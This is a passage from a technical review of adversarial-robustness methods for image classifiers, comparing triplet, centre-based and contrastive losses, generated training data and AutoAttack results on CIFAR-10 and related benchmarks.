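| 28 layers, width 10 | none | 400, best at 91 | 512 | 54.37% |
| 28 layers, width 10 | 1 million | 400 | 512 | 63.35% |
| 28 layers, width 10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 2,048 | 67.31% |
| 70 layers, width 16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 1,024 | 70.69% |

The total gain is 16.32 points, almost five times TLA's lead over AT. More than half of it comes from the first million generated images, although each epoch still used 50,000 images, 15,000 original and 35,000 generated. The last two rows each change several things at once, so their gains can't be divided exactly between data, training time and network size. In a cleaner comparison, with a million images and 400 epochs, the larger network added 2.19 points.

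Generated images help partly by preventing robust overfitting. Without them, the smaller network's AutoAttack score fell from 54.37% at its best epoch to 45.29% at the end. With a million generated images, the final score was as good as the best. Preventing overfitting also makes long training worthwhile. In runs with large batches and no generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered the best score from 54.57% to 53.13%. With 20 million generated images, training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 raised it from 63.69% to 67.31%.

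The quality of the images matters too. With a million generated images, Wang and colleagues reached 57.78% when they ran the diffusion model for only five steps, which gives poor pictures, and 63.35% when they ran it for twenty. On Tiny ImageNet, a generator trained on that dataset alone added only 1.84 points, raising the result from 21.56% to 23.40%. A generator trained on full ImageNet raised it to 31.30%, but that generator had learned from many photographs outside Tiny ImageNet.

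These effects make leaderboard positions a poor guide to the value of a loss term. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) marks entries that use extra data because it gives a clear advantage in both natural and robust accuracy. However, in the 2021 standings, the third-placed CIFAR-10 model counted as having no extra data although it had trained on a million synthetic images. The top two had used extra data, and all three were very large networks.

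Changes to the training method can still improve results. AWP's published 56.17% is about three points higher than the public TRADES model's result on the same type of network, and neither used generated data. The eight methods Luo and colleagues tested gained between 1.28 and 3.82 points from the same 50,000 generated images. Their own newest method reached 62.17% with 200,000 generated images, 100 epochs and a 70-layer network.

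Luo and colleagues present that result as nearly equal to an earlier one that took 100 million images and 2,000 epochs. However, they give the earlier result as 62.20%, while Wang and colleagues list 66.11% for what appears to be the same model. Compared with 66.11%, the recipe that needs less computation is about four points behind.

Wang and colleagues cite TLA among earlier improvements to adversarial training but did not add a triplet loss to their own training. If the triplet loss helps partly by slowing robust overfitting, that benefit should disappear once generated images have removed the overfitting. Any benefit from rearranging the embeddings could remain. Training their million-image configuration with and without the triplet loss would test this with comparatively little compute.

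## Defences that use class centres or many negatives

A triplet compares an anchor with one positive and one negative, so each comparison uses little of the training set's information about where the classes lie. Some defences replace the two comparison images with a centre for each class. Others still compare images, but use every positive and negative in the batch.

### Class centres

The centre loss, a 2016 method from face recognition, charges each image

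½ |h(x) − c_y|²

where h(x) is the image's embedding and c_y is the centre of its class. Training updates the centres from the embeddings in each batch. The loss can't train a network alone, because it is zero when every embedding and every centre is zero, so people add it to the cross-entropy loss.

Unlike the triplet loss, the centre loss has no negative and no margin. In the worked example for TLA, the triplet loss reached zero once the anchor had moved to (0.96, 0.28). If the class centre is at (1, 0), the centre loss at that point is still 0.04, and it keeps pulling until the embedding reaches the centre.

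Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, add a push away from the other classes. With K classes, their loss for one image is

|h(x) − c_y| − 1/(K − 1) · Σ over j ≠ y of ( |h(x) − c_j| + |c_y − c_j| )

The first term pulls the image towards its own centre. The sum pushes both the image and its centre away from all the other centres. On CIFAR-10, the loss compares each image with only ten centres, so training doesn't require a search for negatives. Mustafa and colleagues apply the loss at three depths of the network, alongside cross-entropy.

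This loss has no margin at which the pushing stops. Doubling every embedding and centre doubles all the distances, which lowers the loss whenever it is below zero.

In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) avoid both collapse and unlimited growth by fixing the centres before training. Their loss has the same formula as the centre loss, but it replaces cross-entropy. All the centres have length 10, and the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. For ten classes that angle is about 96 degrees, and the centres have the same arrangement as in neural collapse. Pang and colleagues argue that the huge number of possible triplets makes triplet training slow and unstable, but they did not include a triplet loss in their main comparisons.

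### All positives and negatives at once

A supervised contrastive loss compares an anchor with every other image in the batch. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, write it for an anchor i as

−1/|P(i)| · Σ over p in P(i) of log [ exp(zᵢ · z_p / τ) / Σ over a ≠ i of exp(zᵢ · z_a / τ) ]

Here z is an embedding scaled to length one, P(i) is the set of other images in the batch with the anchor's class, and a runs over all images except the anchor. The temperature τ is a small positive number.

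With one positive and one negative, the formula reduces to log(1 + exp((s_n − s_p)/τ)), where s_p and s_n are the anchor's cosine similarities to the positive and the negative. This is a smooth version of the triplet loss. In the TLA example, s_p starts at 0.80 and s_n at 0.96, which gives a loss of 1.78 with τ = 0.1. After the anchor moves, the two values swap. The triplet loss then falls to zero, but the smooth version only falls to 0.18, so easy triplets still contribute a little.

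The exponentials also make hard negatives dominate automatically, whereas TLA has to search a pool to find one. With τ = 0.1, the loss is about 55 times as sensitive to a negative with a cosine of 0.9 as to one with a cosine of 0.5.

### Three centre-based models under AutoAttack

If separated embeddings were enough for robustness, a network with well-spaced class centres should resist attacks even without adversarial training. Croce and Hein retested three centre-based CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255:

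| | Mustafa, ResNet-110 | Pang, ResNet-32 | Pang, ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | unclear | yes | no |
| Natural accuracy | 89.16% | 80.89% | 93.52% |
| Robust accuracy, as first reported | 32.32% | 55.0% | 31.4% |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 8.16% | 57.07% | 89.48% |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 1.13% | 43.50% | 0.00% |
| Square Attack | 33.91% | 49.73% | 35.82% |
| AutoAttack | 0.28% | 43.48% | 0.00% |

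Croce and Hein say they tested Pang and colleagues' method with and without adversarial training. The reported 55.0% for the ResNet-32 matches a network that Pang and colleagues trained on ten-step untargeted PGD images. The retested network's natural accuracy matches less well, since Pang and colleagues give 81.8% for their network and 80.9% for the cross-entropy baseline. However, the two versions of Auto-PGD differ by more than 13 points on the retested network, compared with half a point on Mądry and colleagues' AT model, so the retested network was probably trained with the centre loss.

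The papers don't settle the question for the third model. Mustafa and colleagues report 27.2% under PGD without adversarial training, 42.5% after training on FGSM images and 46.7% after training on PGD images. None of these matches 32.32%, and none of the three networks has a natural accuracy of 89.16%. The score of 0.28% suggests that the retested network had no effective adversarial training. Training on PGD images also raised natural accuracy from 90.45% to 91.89%, which is odd because adversarial training usually lowers it.

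Of the three, only the one trained on attacked images keeps substantial robustness. Its score of 43.48% is close to the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' AT model and below TLA's 47.41%, though both of those networks are larger. In Pang and colleagues' own tests, the centre loss beat cross-entropy by only 1.1 points under 50-step PGD. The cross-entropy baseline has no AutoAttack score, so it isn't clear whether the centres added anything.

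### Why the original tests missed this

Mustafa and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps of ε/10. This moves a pixel value by at most ε in total, so a pixel that starts at the lower limit can only get back to its natural value. They also tried attacking their own loss together with cross-entropy, which lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on the network without adversarial training, but this attack probably had the same limit on pixel movement. Auto-PGD, with 100 steps and an adaptive step size, reduced the retested network's accuracy to 8.16% using cross-entropy alone.

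Cross-entropy attacks on Pang and colleagues' ResNet-110 probably fail for a different reason, which is that the gradient rounds to zero. The class centres are fixed at length 10 and 96 degrees apart, so the squared distance between any two is about 222. If a class's score is minus half the squared distance from the embedding to that class's centre, an embedding at its own class's centre gives the true class a lead of 111. Each other class then has a probability of about e⁻¹¹¹, which is too small to store in single precision.

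Pang and colleagues knew that standard attacks might fail, so they designed two of their own. The first maximises an embedding's distance from the centre of its true class, and the second minimises its distance to the centre of a target class. The first can fail because an embedding can move away from its own centre without approaching another. For example, an embedding that doubles in length but keeps its direction is far from its centre and still in the right class. The second attack avoids this problem but aims at only one chosen class, while AutoAttack tries nine target classes.

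Pang and colleagues also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from random samples. Raising the number of samples from 128 to 8,192 cut accuracy from 57.0% to 37.0%, close to the 36.0% under ten-step PGD. They took this similarity as evidence that the robustness was real. The comparison is a reasonable check for masked gradients, but two attacks can give similar results because they use the same poor objective.

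### Why natural separation does not carry over

Mustafa and colleagues justify their loss with a condition that would guarantee robustness. Suppose no allowed attack can move an embedding by more than λ. If the embeddings of natural images from different classes are always more than 2λ apart, an attacked image stays closer to its original than to any natural image of another class. The argument is sound, but training on natural images increases the distance between classes without limiting λ.

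Multiplying every embedding by ten puts the classes ten times as far apart, but every attack also moves an embedding ten times as far, so the network makes exactly the same mistakes as before.

Fixed centres rule out this rescaling, but the network's output can still change abruptly between classes. For example, if each image is a single number, natural images of class A might lie between 0 and 0.4, and those of class B between 0.6 and 1. One network could switch from A's centre to B's at 0.41, and another at 0.5. Both map every natural image to its class centre, so any loss computed only on natural embeddings is the same for both. With a perturbation limit of 0.05, an attacker can fool the first network by changing 0.40 to 0.42, but can't fool the second. Training can favour the second network over the first only if it also takes into account inputs between the natural images.

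Contrastive training on natural images has the same weakness. Park and colleagues measured the smallest distance between training images and test images of different classes in a ResNet-18. The distance was 1.36 with ordinary training and 3.55 with the supervised contrastive loss, but with the contrastive loss it fell to 1.45 under a PGD attack. The contrastively trained network's accuracy was 93.44% on natural images, 17.90% under PGD and 0.02% under AutoAttack.

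### Class centres with adversarial training

More recent methods, including the four from 2024 and 2025 described below, combine these losses with attacked images. None of the four includes a triplet loss in its main experiments, so those experiments can show whether shaping the embeddings helps, but not whether centres or contrastive losses work better than triplets.

Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, introduced Adv-DPNP. Each class has one vector that serves both as its centre and as its weight vector in the last layer, so the centres and the class boundaries can't drift apart. All the centres have length 40. The loss has four parts:

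- cross-entropy on natural and attacked images;
- a centre loss, (λ/2)|h(x) − c_y|², on both kinds of image;
- a term that pushes each centre away from the nearest other centre;
- a TRADES-style penalty when the network's outputs for a natural image and its attacked copy differ.

The class centres are meant to learn only from natural images, while attacked images update the rest of the network, so that attacks don't shift the centres. The separation isn't complete, because the published algorithm also updates the centres using the TRADES-style penalty, which depends on both the natural and the attacked images. The paper doesn't test a version that also updates the centres from attacked images, so it's unknown how much this choice helps.

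The baselines are well matched, since every model is a ResNet-18 trained for 110 epochs with the same schedule. MART, one of the baselines, is a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images. The spread ratios below are the spread within classes divided by the spread between them, so lower values mean tighter and better separated classes.

| CIFAR-10 | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack | Spread ratio, natural | Spread ratio, attacked | Smallest angle between centres |
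|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.39% | 0.0% | 0.029 | 0.597 | 75.5° |
| AT | 83.78% | 48.20% | 0.082 | 0.161 | 64.9° |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 49.00% | 0.156 | 0.254 | 74.1° |
| MART | 79.60% | 48.18% | 0.099 | 0.189 | 58.5° |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 49.18% | 0.059 | 0.084 | 94.5° |

Adv-DPNP shapes the embeddings as intended. Its centres are almost as far apart as ten centres can be, and its spread ratio under attack is about half that of AT. Yet its accuracy under AutoAttack is only 0.98 points higher than AT's, and it correctly classifies only 18 more of the 10,000 test images than TRADES does. TRADES has a worse spread ratio than AT but slightly higher robust accuracy. The undefended network has the tightest classes on natural images but no robustness.

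Adv-DPNP's benefit is clearer on natural images, where it beats TRADES by 3.25 points at almost the same robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it again has the best natural accuracy, 59.77%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack, 25.39%, is slightly below that of MART (25.61%) and of a baseline that fixes the length of the embeddings and adds an angular margin (25.73%). The paper does not remove the loss terms one at a time, so the centres may not be responsible for all of the gain in natural accuracy.

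### Contrastive losses with attacked images

*C-LEAD* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sur, 2025) uses a contrastive loss without class labels. The anchor is a natural image, and its positives are copies of that image attacked with PGD and C&W. All other images count as negatives. On CIFAR-10, about a tenth of them belong to the anchor's own class, so the loss pushes apart images that a class-based loss would pull together. Ghosh and colleagues then freeze the network and train a new last layer to classify.

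C-LEAD was tested only with FGSM, PGD and C&W, not with AutoAttack. At a limit of 0.03, the defended ResNet-50 scored 68.67% under PGD and 55.28% under FGSM. PGD takes many steps and is normally the stronger attack, so the higher score under PGD suggests that it was getting stuck, as with thermometer encoding. PGD also left the undefended ResNet-50 with 15.59% accuracy, while the undefended networks of Mustafa and colleagues and Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues fell to almost zero. The baselines compared with C-LEAD come from several papers and use different networks. These results give little reason to think that C-LEAD is robust.

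*MOREL* (Hotegni and Peitz, 2024) adds two terms to the TRADES or MART loss. One rewards a high cosine similarity between a natural image and its attacked copy, and the other is a supervised contrastive loss over all natural and attacked images in the batch. Both use a separate 128-dimensional embedding, in which an attention module combines information from images of the same class. Hotegni and Peitz discard these extra parts after training.

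These settings give the contrastive loss almost no influence. Its total weight is about one millionth, compared with 0.9 for the TRADES or MART loss. Each batch also contains only eight natural images, so on CIFAR-10 an anchor's only positive is its own attacked copy nearly half the time.

Under 100-step PGD on CIFAR-10, the best MOREL model scored 56.46% and MART 56.36%. In the comparison with TRADES, MOREL scored 54.33% and TRADES 54.22%. By the end of training, MOREL's lead had grown to 4.7 points over MART and 3.1 over TRADES, so MOREL may reduce robust overfitting. But Hotegni and Peitz kept the original settings for the baselines, and differences in batch size or learning rate could have the same effect. They did not use AutoAttack or test the new terms separately.

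Adversarial Feature Alignment (AFA), from Park and colleagues, is the closest of these methods to TLA. The anchor is an adversarial image, and all its positives and negatives are natural. Unlike TLA, AFA runs PGD on the contrastive loss, to find an image whose embedding is as far as possible from its own class relative to the other classes. Training minimises this worst-case loss together with an ordinary contrastive loss on natural images, then fits the last layer on adversarial images.

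| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 83.77% | 49.18% | 38.15% | 14.57% |
| TRADES | 80.84% | 51.23% | 40.03% | 15.58% |
| AWP | 80.40% | 54.71% | 49.57% | – |
| AFA | 91.01% | 57.77% | 52.05% | 19.02% |

Weak baselines inflate AFA's lead of almost 14 points over AT, which is far larger than any lead reported for a triplet loss. With the same type of network, Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues got 48.20% from AT and 49.00% from TRADES on CIFAR-10. AFA beats those scores by three to four points, but its 19.02% on CIFAR-100 is about six points below their plain AT.

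Part of the evidence for AFA is an ablation in which Park and colleagues used only attacked images in the contrastive loss. Accuracy under PGD was 43.04%, compared with 57.77% for AFA, so natural positives and negatives may matter a lot. However, AFA's accuracy rose slightly when the attack took more steps, which shouldn't happen if PGD is working well. An attack on the AFA loss fooled the network on fewer images than ordinary PGD did.

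Park and colleagues also tried AFA with a million generated images, in a setup like that of Wang and colleagues. This is close to the experiment missing for the triplet loss. They added AFA to TRADES on a wide residual network, with the same batch size and number of epochs. Natural accuracy rose from 90.91% with TRADES alone to 91.79%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 63.07% to 62.94%.
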